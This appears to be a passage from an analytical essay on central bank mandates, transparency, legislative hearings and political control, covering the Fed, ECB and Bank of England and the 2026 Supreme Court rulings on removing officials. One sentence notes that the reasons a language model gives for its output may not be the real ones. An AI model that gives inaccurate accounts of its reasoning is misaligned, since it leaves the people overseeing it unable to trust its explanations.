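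The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) compares the United States with three economies in which price stability is the predominant goal. Inflation averaged 2.1% in the United States and 1.7% in the eurozone between 2000 and 2020, and 4.5% and 4.2% between 2021 and 2025. Japan and Switzerland had lower inflation in both periods, but both also went through years of falling prices, which their central banks did not want. Unemployment shows no clear pattern either, since it was lower in Japan and Switzerland than in the United States but higher in the eurozone. The four economies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a mandate, but it gives little support to the claim that an employment goal makes low inflation unattainable.

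Poor forecasts explain the Federal Reserve's slow response to inflation in 2021 better than its employment goal does. In June 2021, officials expected inflation of between 1.6% and 2.5% in 2022, and it turned out to be 6.6%. The employment goal may have made them hesitate at first, because American unemployment was still 6.1% in April 2021, when inflation began to rise. But unemployment had dropped below 5% by September, and they did not raise interest rates until the following March. A central bank with a single goal and the same forecasts could have made the same mistake, so the delay is weak evidence against having two goals.

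Some American legislators still want the Federal Reserve to have a single goal. The *Price Stability Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House Financial Services Committee sent to the full House in June 2026, would remove employment from the Federal Reserve's mandate. Supporters argue that monetary policy cannot raise employment permanently, so the central bank should concentrate on what it can control. The premise is widely accepted, but the conclusion does not clearly follow from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve's own economic model implies that tight policy can hold employment down for several years, which is long enough to matter to the people who lose their jobs.

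In New Zealand, by contrast, the pressure has been to broaden the mandate. Before the November 2026 election, Labour promised to restore the employment goal, and New Zealand First, a member of the governing coalition, also favoured this. Richardson called the idea "monetary policy vandalism", while economists quoted in BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* thought it would make little difference. The preliminary count gave the coalition parties 67 of the 131 seats. EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026) reports that analysts at Brown Brothers Harriman, an American bank, saw a change of mandate as less likely after the vote.

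### The side effects of a narrow goal

An institution's decisions can have effects that its mandate doesn't mention. Higher interest rates, for example, hurt people with large debts and benefit people with savings. An environmental regulator with a legal mandate to limit pollution will normally still consider what its rules cost workers and businesses. A central bank that considers only prices, by contrast, affects the distribution of income without having to discuss it. Van 't Klooster argues that a narrow mandate impoverishes the bank's reasoning in this way. Officials can ignore inequality, and those who care about it have to present it as a matter of price stability.

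Large-scale bond buying makes a narrow mandate harder to defend. It raises the value of financial assets, most of which the richest 5% of households own. It may also protect jobs, so its overall effect on inequality is uncertain. Somebody has to weigh these effects, and a mandate confined to prices gives the bank no guidance on how to do it.

Persson and Tabellini's proposal to make central banks responsible for financial stability, mentioned earlier, deals with one such side effect. In their model, κ is the cost of each unit of bond buying, through a higher risk of financial crisis, and γ is the fraction of it that the bank takes into account. In a slump with interest rates at zero, it then pushes output above the level that a bank following the best commitment would choose. The difference is

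(1 − q)(1 − γ)κ / (1 + λ),

where q is the probability that interest rates hit zero. The error disappears when γ is 1, which is what the additional goal is meant to achieve. If the goal instead made officials too afraid of crises, γ would exceed 1 and they would buy too few bonds.

Financial stability, however, is the sort of task that Holmström and Milgrom warned about. No monthly figure tracks it, and Persson and Tabellini acknowledge that it has a different time horizon from inflation and that financial innovation keeps changing how a central bank can pursue it. Tucker proposes defining the goal as resilience, meaning the financial system's ability to keep providing its core services under stress. Elected politicians would decide how much stress the system should withstand. This would make the task easier to monitor and would leave politicians to choose between a safer financial system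 and cheaper credit if the two conflict.

A broader mandate also requires broader knowledge. Van 't Klooster cites data on twenty central banks in rich countries between 1950 and 2000, where 47% of board members had never worked outside finance or the bureaucracy. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. Adding inequality or the environment to the mandate would give such people authority over subjects in which they have no special competence. The argument for a broader mandate is therefore a better reason to have central bankers consider side effects than to give them more goals.

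### How mandates widen without a vote

Central banks acquired much of their present reach without any change to their goals. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the European Central Bank mostly lent fixed amounts to commercial banks against safe collateral. It then began lending them as much as they asked for and bought €185 billion of bonds issued by five heavily indebted governments. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on a larger programme of bond purchases, mainly of government bonds. The EU treaty prohibits the bank from lending to governments, but it defended its purchases in court as part of its duty to keep prices stable. European governments voted for some of its new roles, such as supervising individual banks, but not for the expanded lending or the bond purchases.

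New instruments force a central bank to make new kinds of choices, even if it can claim that nothing else has changed. Unlike an interest rate, which applies to everyone, a bond purchase helps a particular borrower. Van 't Klooster reports that the European Central Bank bought bonds issued by oil and gas companies, carmakers and the airline Ryanair, but none issued by producers of sustainable energy. The bank meant to follow the market rather than favour any industry, but such a policy gives more support to industries that borrow heavily through bonds, as oil companies do.

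The European Central Bank changed this policy on its own initiative. In July 2021 it adopted a climate plan, and from October 2022 it favoured companies with better climate records when it bought bonds. It cited the financial risks of climate change and its secondary objective as justification. The Bank of England made a similar change to its own purchases of company bonds in 2021, but only after the Chancellor, an elected politician, had publicly added the transition to a low-carbon economy to its remit.

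Tucker would restrict such choices by requiring a central bank that buys private bonds to cover as many sectors as possible and to select individual bonds by formula. This would prevent officials from rewarding industries they like. The purchases would still favour large, established borrowers if the formula copied the bond market, which is biased towards them. A legislature could reasonably decide to accept or correct that bias, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the central bank.

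### The German court's ruling of May 2020

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried to limit this expansion. Several groups of German citizens had filed complaints arguing that the European Central Bank's government bond purchases went beyond monetary policy, which the treaties had given to the bank, into economic policy, which remained with the member states. The European Union's highest court had approved the purchases in 2018, but the German judges voted seven to one not to follow its decision.

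The judges objected that the bank had not shown its purchases to be proportionate, which would have meant weighing the benefit for inflation against the effects on savers, house prices, public debt and companies that would otherwise have failed. They did not find that the bank was illegally financing governments. They gave its Governing Council three months to show that it had weighed these effects, or the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

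The Governing Council discussed proportionality in June, and the Bundesbank passed supporting documents to the German government and parliament. Parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the court rejected requests to enforce its ruling more strictly.

The ruling is awkward for anyone who wants a narrow mandate, because the bank had to weigh effects outside its task of keeping prices stable to prove that it had stayed within that task. No legislature had told it how much harm to savers a given amount of inflation was worth, so the comparison required more political judgment. But the ruling did make the bank give reasons for a choice it was making anyway. It would have been more democratic for a parliament to decide how to weigh these effects, but a court can only ask whether the bank has considered them.

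### Goals that the law leaves to the bank

Van 't Klooster concludes from such cases that central bankers choose their goals as well as their instruments, even when the law appears to let them choose only the instruments. Mandates that refer to "currency purchasing power" in Colombia or "stability of the currency" in Australia are as open to interpretation as Japan's. The European Central Bank has revised its own definition of price stability twice, in 2003 and 2021, although the treaty does not explicitly give it this task. Central banks with very different laws have also adopted much the same policy, an inflation target that they are willing to miss temporarily to protect output. This suggests that central bankers' shared beliefs have influenced policy more than the wording of their mandates has.

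Even a numerical target from the government leaves an important choice open. After the Brexit vote, the Bank of England knew what inflation rate the Treasury wanted, but it chose to tolerate higher inflation and cut interest rates. Inflation reached 3.1% in November 2017. Van 't Klooster contrasts this with the Bundesbank, which would not let inflation rise after German reunification and so caused a deep recession. The two shocks were different, so the comparison does not show which bank chose better. But in each case unelected officials decided how many jobs to risk for lower inflation, and their mandate did not specify how to make that trade-off.

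The value of λ can also change without a change in the law. In 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would respond when employment fell short of its maximum level, but not simply because employment exceeded that level. It dropped this distinction in 2025. Wong and Woods reported in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment* (2026) that the new chair seemed to be moving away from treating employment as equal in importance to price stability. Tucker argues that a specific objective would prevent politicians from changing policy through appointments in this way. With a vague objective, a president who cannot persuade Congress to remove the employment goal can appoint people who give it less weight.

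Van 't Klooster wants elected governments to reconsider these arrangements and suggests three reforms. Legislatures could add goals and say how to weigh them, governments could take a larger part in choosing instruments and settling conflicts between goals, and central banks could recruit people with a wider range of expertise. Writing the weights into law would be the most direct way to return the choice of λ to elected politicians, though they would have to agree on a number and foresee the situations it would apply to. Someone would have to supply that number before a program could optimise an objective, although a committee of people can start work without it. Britain's annual remit gives politicians a more modest say. It lets the Chancellor respond to new circumstances, but only in public. The Chancellor could also use it to specify how quickly inflation should return to target after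 a shock, which would take back part of the choice that the committee made in 2016.

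## Hearings, published reasoning and transparency

When the law lets officials decide how many jobs to risk for lower inflation, the public can at least ask them to explain the choice. Blinder argued in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that a central bank in a democracy owes the public an explanation of what it is doing, why, and what it expects to achieve. While on the Federal Reserve's board, he had often criticised its "penchant for obfuscation".

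Central banks now publish far more than they once did. This transparency makes them easier to hold to account, but does not by itself make them accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an official and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The official has to inform the forum about his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may then face consequences. Bovens thinks a penalty must be possible, even if none is imposed, because otherwise the official is only supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras.

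### From the decision to the transcript

The Bank of England starts preparing its explanation of an interest rate decision before it makes the decision. Every quarter, about six weeks before a meeting, staff begin drafting a three-year forecast, which they revise with the rate-setting committee until the committee approves it. The committee's nine members then vote on the interest rate. Since 2015 the Bank has published the minutes and the forecast on the day it announces the decision, according to the Bank's *Inflation Report to become Monetary Policy Report* (2019). This followed a review by Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a paragraph from each member explaining their views, a change listed in the Bank's *An overview of upcoming changes to the Bank's monetary policy communications*.

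The Governor of the Bank of England takes questions from journalists, and later from a committee of the House of Commons. Transcripts of the meetings are published after eight years, by which time most of the members have left. The government learns what was said sooner, because a Treasury observer attends. Two of the Bank's overseers also attended in November 2016, according to the transcript.

The Federal Reserve follows a similar sequence and publishes its transcripts after five years. The European Central Bank has been more secretive. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, note that it published no minutes before 2015 and that its minutes from that period will stay closed for 30 years. The bank now publishes an account of each meeting, but not how individual members voted.

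| Device | Information | Who asks questions | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and minutes | The decision, the reasons and any disagreement | Nobody | Damage to the reputation of the bank or a member |
| Forecast | Expected inflation and the assumptions behind it | Nobody | Embarrassment if it is wrong |
| Press conference | Further explanation | Journalists | Bad publicity |
| Legislative hearing | Further explanation | Elected politicians | Bad publicity, or a change in the law |
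| Open letter | Why inflation missed the target and what the bank will do | The finance minister, in a reply | Bad publicity |
| Transcript | What each member said | Nobody, since it appears years later | Damage to a member's later reputation |

None of these devices can remove an official, so the formal consequences depend on the separate rules for appointment and dismissal.

### Explaining a missed target

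The open letter that Gordon Brown introduced in 1997 is unusual because it has a numerical trigger. The Governor must write to the Chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, and again after three months if it is still that far off. The rules, set out in HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, require the Governor to explain why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target, and what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. On paper, the last requirement makes the committee reveal something about λ, the weight it places on output.

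The Governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote one of these letters on 30 April 2026, after inflation reached 3.3%. Bailey (2026) attributed this mainly to the conflict in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised the average price of petrol from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 in April. Bank staff expected inflation of 3.3% in the third quarter, 1.4 percentage points higher than they had forecast in February. The committee had kept its interest rate at 3.75%.

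Bailey was much less specific about the trade-off. He promised that inflation would return to 2% "sustainably in the medium term", but gave no date. He listed the factors the committee considers without explaining how much inflation it would accept to protect output. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the Chancellor's reply of the same day, acknowledged the forecast. The exchange gave the public a good account of what had caused the inflation, but explained the political choice that followed poorly.

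The letters can also become routine. The rule guarantees an explanation, but the fourth letter in less than a year is probably less embarrassing than the first. HM Treasury (2025) published one in June 2025. Bailey (2025) wrote again in September, when the latest inflation figure was 3.8%, and in December, when it was 3.2%.

### What legislators ask

Hearings let elected politicians press for details that a letter leaves out. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies before a committee of each house of Congress twice a year, for a total of four regular hearings. The president of the European Central Bank also appears four times a year before a committee of the European Parliament, in sessions called the Monetary Dialogue. Many scholars have recommended that the Parliament copy Congress, which has a reputation for tougher oversight.

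Akbik (2025), in *Is the grass really greener on the other side?*, tested that reputation by classifying 1,014 questions from regular hearings between March 2020 and March 2022, when both banks were responding to the pandemic in similar ways. The categories, from weakest to strongest, are requests for an opinion, for information, for a justification, for a change of policy, and for someone to be punished.

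Members of Congress asked 3.4 times as many questions as members of the European Parliament, but mostly wanted information. Members of the European Parliament asked the European Central Bank longer questions, divided almost equally between requests for opinion, information and justification. In 2021, for example, the Spanish member Luis Garicano asked the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, why she was not more worried that American inflation would spread to Europe. Members also made some demands for change, mainly on climate policy. Akbik concludes that the European Central Bank was held to a higher standard.

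This conclusion depends partly on how Akbik classifies questions. In 2020, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, whether jobs were coming back at the same rate for Black and white Americans. She then led him through figures showing that white unemployment had fallen to 12.4% while Black unemployment had risen to 16.8%. Each question asked for information, but together they made a criticism. Akbik also leaves out extra hearings that Congress held on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, because the European Parliament had no equivalent. The study is convincing evidence that more questions do not mean more accountability, but weaker evidence that the European Parliament does better overall.

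Congress also has more power than the European Parliament to act on the answers, although the Parliament's members may ask for stronger justifications. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's mandate by passing a law, but this usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. The European Central Bank's mandate is part of a treaty, and the Parliament has only a consultative role in changing it.

Hearings mostly concentrate on the right subjects. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues (2023) used text analysis to study hearings of the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve between 1999 and 2019. The topics largely followed each bank's mandate, and the tone became more negative as inflation moved away from its target. But legislators reacted more to inflation above the target than below it, which is a weakness when interest rates are near zero and inflation is too low.

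The hearings add less for ordinary citizens. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues (2022) found in *Does the European Central Bank speak differently when in parliament?* that the bank mainly used the hearings to elaborate on decisions it had already explained to journalists, and did not use simpler language. Three of the four researchers worked at the bank, which makes this unflattering result more credible. Monnet proposes in *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies* a European Credit Council to strengthen the Parliament's ability to deliberate on credit policies.

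### When the Federal Reserve's meetings went on the record

Greater openness might also change the discussion it is meant to reveal. The Federal Reserve had recorded its rate-setting meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members expected the same for future ones. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

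The discovery created a natural experiment, because members had spoken freely before it and knew afterwards that outsiders would read their words. In theory, this could have two opposite effects on members who want to look competent. They may prepare more carefully, which economists call discipline, but they may also avoid standing out in case they are wrong, which is called conformity. Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, who have yet to establish a reputation.

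Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. They used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each person's speech concerns each topic. They also counted words, questions and numbers. Their main model is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φTₜEᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where y is a measure of how member i spoke at meeting t, E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and T is 1 after the discovery and 0 before. The term αᵢ accounts for each member's usual habits, and δₜ for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession. The number of interest is φ, which shows whether publicity changed newcomers more than veterans.

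The meetings had two main parts, and the effects differed between them. In the first part, members described the state of the economy, usually from prepared remarks. The estimate of φ for the count of numbers in this part was −0.21, which means that a newcomer's count rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. That increase was roughly half the earlier average. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics. Both changes suggest better preparation.

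Greenspan then stated his preference, and the members debated what to do. Relative to veterans, newcomers made about a third fewer statements in this debate than the earlier average would imply, and asked about half as many questions. They also kept to a narrower set of topics and were slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence much as Google ranks web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues later take up the topics he or she raised, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

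The evidence for both effects has weaknesses. When the researchers pretended that the discovery had happened in October 1990, they found a similarly large increase in newcomers' use of numbers, although it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Other measures of preparation did not show this false effect. For conformity, a hand-coded record of who disagreed gave no significant result in the same model. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had used that record in 2008 to show that disagreement fell after the discovery, but they compared only averages before and after.

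Published transcripts also leave out what members say outside meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The transcript study found stronger effects among the presidents of the regional banks, who had fewer chances for such conversations. The study is good evidence that publicity changes how officials talk, even with a five-year delay. It is still unknown whether they set better interest rates as a result, since a member can influence what a meeting discusses without being right.

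### An outside audit of the Bank of England

After the inflation of 2021 to 2023, the Bank of England's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on access that legislators and journalists rarely get. Bernanke conducted about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 decision, and attended the meetings at which the committee made it.

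Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of six other central banks and of other British forecasters. The errors came largely from shocks that almost nobody had predicted, such as the war in Ukraine. A formal evaluation in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate relative to common benchmarks.

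The more serious criticism concerned how the Bank made its forecasts. Some software was out of date, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff tended to make small changes to the previous forecast and to use their own judgement to "paper over problems with the models", which could make them slower to notice that the economy had changed. An outsider could hardly find these faults from the published figures alone.

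Bernanke made twelve recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of them. Reuters (2025) reported that the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, described the new format of the minutes and quarterly report as part of the response. The review therefore led to changes, although the Bank chose the reviewer and decided how to respond.

Some economists thought the Bernanke review of the Bank of England's forecasting was too gentle. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, called its language diplomatic and identified further failings. Their paper is among many responses collected in *The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024), in which Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the exercise "a huge missed opportunity". Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*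 suggests that the Bank had relied too heavily on the assumption that people would keep expecting low inflation. The review's remit covered only forecasting and how the Bank used it, so it did not judge whether the committee had struck the right balance between inflation and jobs.

### Can outsiders check the stated reasons?

All these devices rely on officials' own explanations, and a committee could settle on an interest rate first and then look for respectable reasons to support it. The forecast is especially open to this because the committee approves the forecast it later cites. The Bank of England's forecast also assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the committee disagrees. Bernanke warned that the central forecast therefore does not, by itself, give a clear rationale for the decision.

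Disagreement within the committee is one check on its decisions. In April 2026, Pill alone voted to raise the rate to 4%, and Megan Greene joined him in June, according to AJ Bell's *BoE head insists it is "not complacent" about tackling UK inflation*. Pill had the same data and target as the majority, so his dissent showed that these alone did not determine the decision. But publishing the debate may weaken this check if publicity makes newcomers less willing to disagree, as the transcript study suggests.

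Public data are another check on a central bank, provided that the bank doesn't collect them itself. Britain's inflation figures come from the Office for National Statistics, and anyone can look up the price of petrol. New Zealand's central bank was harder to check in 1995, when it judged itself partly by its own measure of "underlying" inflation.

Outsiders can also test a bank's excuse for a missed forecast by rerunning the forecast. Suppose a bank predicted inflation of 2%, inflation reached 5%, and the bank blamed energy prices. If the same model predicts 4% when given the actual energy prices, they account for two points of the three-point error. The remaining point comes from other shocks, the model or the bank's judgement. Bernanke recommended this kind of test. The Bank of England now publishes a spreadsheet for comparing successive forecasts, but outsiders also need the model to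 run the full test.

Rival forecasts help in judging a central bank's forecasts only if the rivals think independently. If every forecaster relies on the same mistaken theory, a bank can be badly wrong without looking worse than anyone else. Bernanke acknowledged that any faults in method behind the recent errors were common to central banks in general. Forecasts can eventually be checked against actual inflation, but only after a long delay, and the result depends partly on luck. A run of errors in the same direction is therefore better evidence of a faulty method than a single large error.

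These checks can show that a reason is bad, but not that a good reason was the real one. Arthur Burns could offer economic arguments for low interest rates in 1971 while recording Richard Nixon's demands in his private diary. The reasons a language model gives for its output may also not be the real ones. For central banks, this matters less if the stated reasons help outsiders predict what officials will do next. A committee that keeps rates low because it thinks a shock is temporary should raise them once the shock proves persistent. If it finds a new reason to wait each time, outsiders have grounds for suspicion even if they don't know anyone's motives.

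## Appointment, dismissal and override

Outsiders who find fault with a central bank's reasons for its policy cannot change that policy, but an elected government can. It chooses the bank's officials and, depending on the country, may also dismiss them, give the bank an order, or ask the legislature to change the law governing the bank. Politicians could end the bank's independence by using any of these powers freely, so most countries have made them slow, conditional or embarrassing to use.

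### Choosing and dismissing central bankers

Appointment is the power politicians use most, and it is usually limited by long, staggered terms. On the Federal Reserve's board of seven, one term ends every two years, so a president who only filled seats as terms ran out would choose two governors in four years and need eight years to choose a majority. In practice, governors often leave early. For example, Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of another governor's term, and President Biden then nominated her for a full term ending in 2038.

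A majority of the board has influence over interest rates beyond its own four votes. The governors hold seven of the twelve votes on rates, and the board also approves the appointment of the regional bank presidents, who hold the other five.

Long terms give central bankers little protection if the government can dismiss them early, so many laws allow dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity. The US Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. No president tried to remove a governor until August 2025, so for more than a century no court had to decide what the phrase meant.

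### Powers to give orders

Canada gave its government a legal power to direct the central bank after a dispute in which it was unclear who was in charge of monetary policy. In the late 1950s James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept money tight while unemployment rose. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, told parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, so voters who disliked it had no minister to blame. By 1961 the government wanted to remove Coyne, but it had no legal way to overrule him, and he refused to resign. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his office vacant. The Senate let Coyne defend himself and rejected the bill. He then resigned, a few months before his term was due to end.

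His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on published terms, which parliament wrote into law in 1967. Under these terms, the bank runs monetary policy, but the finance minister can issue a written directive if the two cannot agree. Rasminsky held that a governor who could not carry out a directive in good conscience should resign.

Britain and Australia have similar powers.

| Country | When the government may give an order | What it must publish | How long the order lasts |
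|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (1967) | After consulting the governor, with the cabinet's approval | The directive | The period stated in the directive |
| Britain (1998) | In "extreme economic circumstances", if the public interest requires it | The order | 28 days, or up to three months if both houses of parliament approve |
| Australia (1959) | After failing to reach agreement with the bank's board | The order and a statement from each side | No fixed limit |

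Australia recently debated whether to keep the government's power to override the central bank. An independent review recommended abolishing the power in 2023, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to do so. Two former treasurers from opposing parties, Paul Keating and Peter Costello, objected that an elected government should make the final decision in an emergency. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes Chalmers needed in the Senate, demanded that he use the power to cut interest rates. He refused, and the reform that parliament passed later that year left the government with a power to override the bank.

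Both sides could find support in this episode. The Greens' demand showed that having a power of direction encourages people to ask for its use, as the reviewers had feared. But Chalmers could refuse without much political damage, which suggests that the power was less dangerous than it looked.

### Why governments leave these powers unused

None of the three governments has ever used its power. A minister who used it would take public responsibility for inflation afterwards. The governor might resign in protest, and investors might demand higher interest rates on the government's debt. A minister who wants looser policy can usually get some of it with less risk by appointing a sympathetic governor or by waiting.

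A government's power to override its central bank may affect policy even if it is never used. In Lohmann's model, the bank gives way to avoid being overridden. But the power would also go unused if the bank ignored it because it was too embarrassing for the government to use. The absence of override orders therefore doesn't show whether the power affects policy.

The clearer benefit of a power of direction is that it settles who is responsible. A Canadian finance minister who issues no directive has in effect accepted the bank's policy, and can no longer disown it as Fleming did. The power also helps a governor resist private pressure, because the governor can ask the minister to put the order in writing and publish it.

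American presidents have no such power to direct the central bank. Truman and Nixon had to rely on meetings and persuasion, and a president who fails to persuade the Fed's officials can only try to replace them. This may be one reason the recent American conflict has been about dismissal. A power of direction probably would not have prevented that conflict, though, because publicity deters only a government that would be embarrassed to give the order, and Donald Trump has demanded lower rates in public for years.

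### Two rulings on the same day

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed a president to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

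In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. Otherwise, those officials would not answer to the president, and voters could not hold the president responsible for what they did. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the same logic applies to the agencies for labour relations and product safety, where Trump had also dismissed board members.

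The second case began in August 2025, when a housing official appointed by Trump accused Cook of mortgage fraud. The official alleged that she had declared two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. Trump called on her to resign less than half an hour after the official posted the accusation online, and announced within a week that he had fired her. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime.

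In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons for removing a governor, that almost any concern about a governor's integrity was sufficient cause, and that no court could keep Cook in office while she sued. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four, because accepting any one of them would let a president remove governors at will. Trump had also failed to give Cook proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She could therefore stay in office while her case continued.

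### Why the central bank was different

The Court's main reason was historical. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and placed it under directors who answered only to private shareholders. The president appointed just five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. The majority concluded that the founders had wanted to keep politicians from controlling monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

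The Court also gave a practical reason that resembles the argument about time inconsistency. Governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth, so mere public suspicion that politicians control the central bank can do harm. The majority quoted Alexander Hamilton, who warned in 1790 that such suspicion would "continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in Slaughter's case and dissented in Cook's, found the two rulings hard to reconcile. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked, as quoted by Talking Points Memo. The historical parallel is loose, because the president appoints every Federal Reserve governor and the board writes and enforces rules for private banks. That looks much like the executive power that led the Court to end Slaughter's protection from dismissal. The practical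 reason for the carveout is stronger, but it could apply equally to other agencies whose work suffers when politicians think only of the next election.

The exception is narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court may judge other agencies by whether they have a counterpart from the founding era. Such a counterpart would be hard to find for a new American agency that used an AI system to set binding economic rules, so a president could probably dismiss the agency's heads at will, however strongly Congress had tried to protect them.

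### What the Court left undefined

The Court did not decide what counts as cause. Cook wanted to limit cause to a short list of grounds, such as neglect of duty, but the majority found this too strict and instead required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for office or is an excuse to appoint someone "more congenial". The Court did not apply this test to Cook's mortgages, and it noted in a footnote that nothing stopped Trump from "trying again" with proper notice and a hearing.

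The limits of the exception are also unclear. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection. A later court might protect interest-rate decisions but let the president control bank supervision, though the same seven governors are responsible for both.

The protection may be less fragile than the five-to-four vote suggests. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Trump had sufficient cause and would have either avoided the constitutional question or struck the protection down. The other three dissenters objected mainly that the Court was settling difficult questions too early, so they might still uphold the protection in a later case.

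### The conflict in December 2026

Trump's administration dropped its appeal in July, and in August he notified Cook that he was again considering removing her. In October he set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to advise on whether there was cause. Its hearing would be closed to the public, but the White House would publish a transcript, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (Rugaber, 2026).

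The White House moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December. Cook's lawyer wrote on 16 November that she would not attend under the current rules. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that he objected to Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, sitting on the committee and asked for time to study the evidence. Both sides have asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit and plan to update the judge in early January, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). As of early December 2026, Cook remains a governor, and the courts have yet to rule on whether her mortgage applications are cause for dismissal.

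The chairmanship changed hands more conventionally, when Jerome Powell's term ended in May 2026 and Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, succeeded him. The Justice Department had earlier opened a criminal investigation into Powell's testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*), and the department ended the investigation in April, which removed a major obstacle to Warsh's confirmation. Trump had threatened to fire Powell if he stayed on as a governor, but Powell stayed, which denied Trump another seat to fill. If Trump could replace Cook, his appointees would have a majority on the board.

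Warsh has not delivered the lower rates that Trump wants. In September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate, and Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider committee. The chair has only one of twelve votes, so a president who has already chosen the chair might still want to remove an ordinary governor. For the same reason, the increase does not show how far Warsh would resist the president on his own.

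### The case for more political control

Some critics of the Federal Reserve think its officials have too much protection. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, complain that officials may have to resign over personal share trading but not over ruinous policy. They blame groupthink for the inflation that began in 2021, and point out that the Federal Reserve was still buying mortgage bonds in 2022, when house prices had risen 20% in a year. They also object that officials make political choices, such as which borrowers to support in a crisis, without answering to voters.

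They propose shorter terms for governors and would let the president dismiss them at will. To stop the president from dominating monetary policy, they would nationalise the twelve regional banks, let state governors choose the banks' directors, and give all twelve regional presidents a vote at every meeting. If the board kept its seven seats, the president's appointees would have seven of nineteen votes, compared with seven of twelve today. Separate bodies under presidential appointees would take over bank supervision and lending to favoured sectors.

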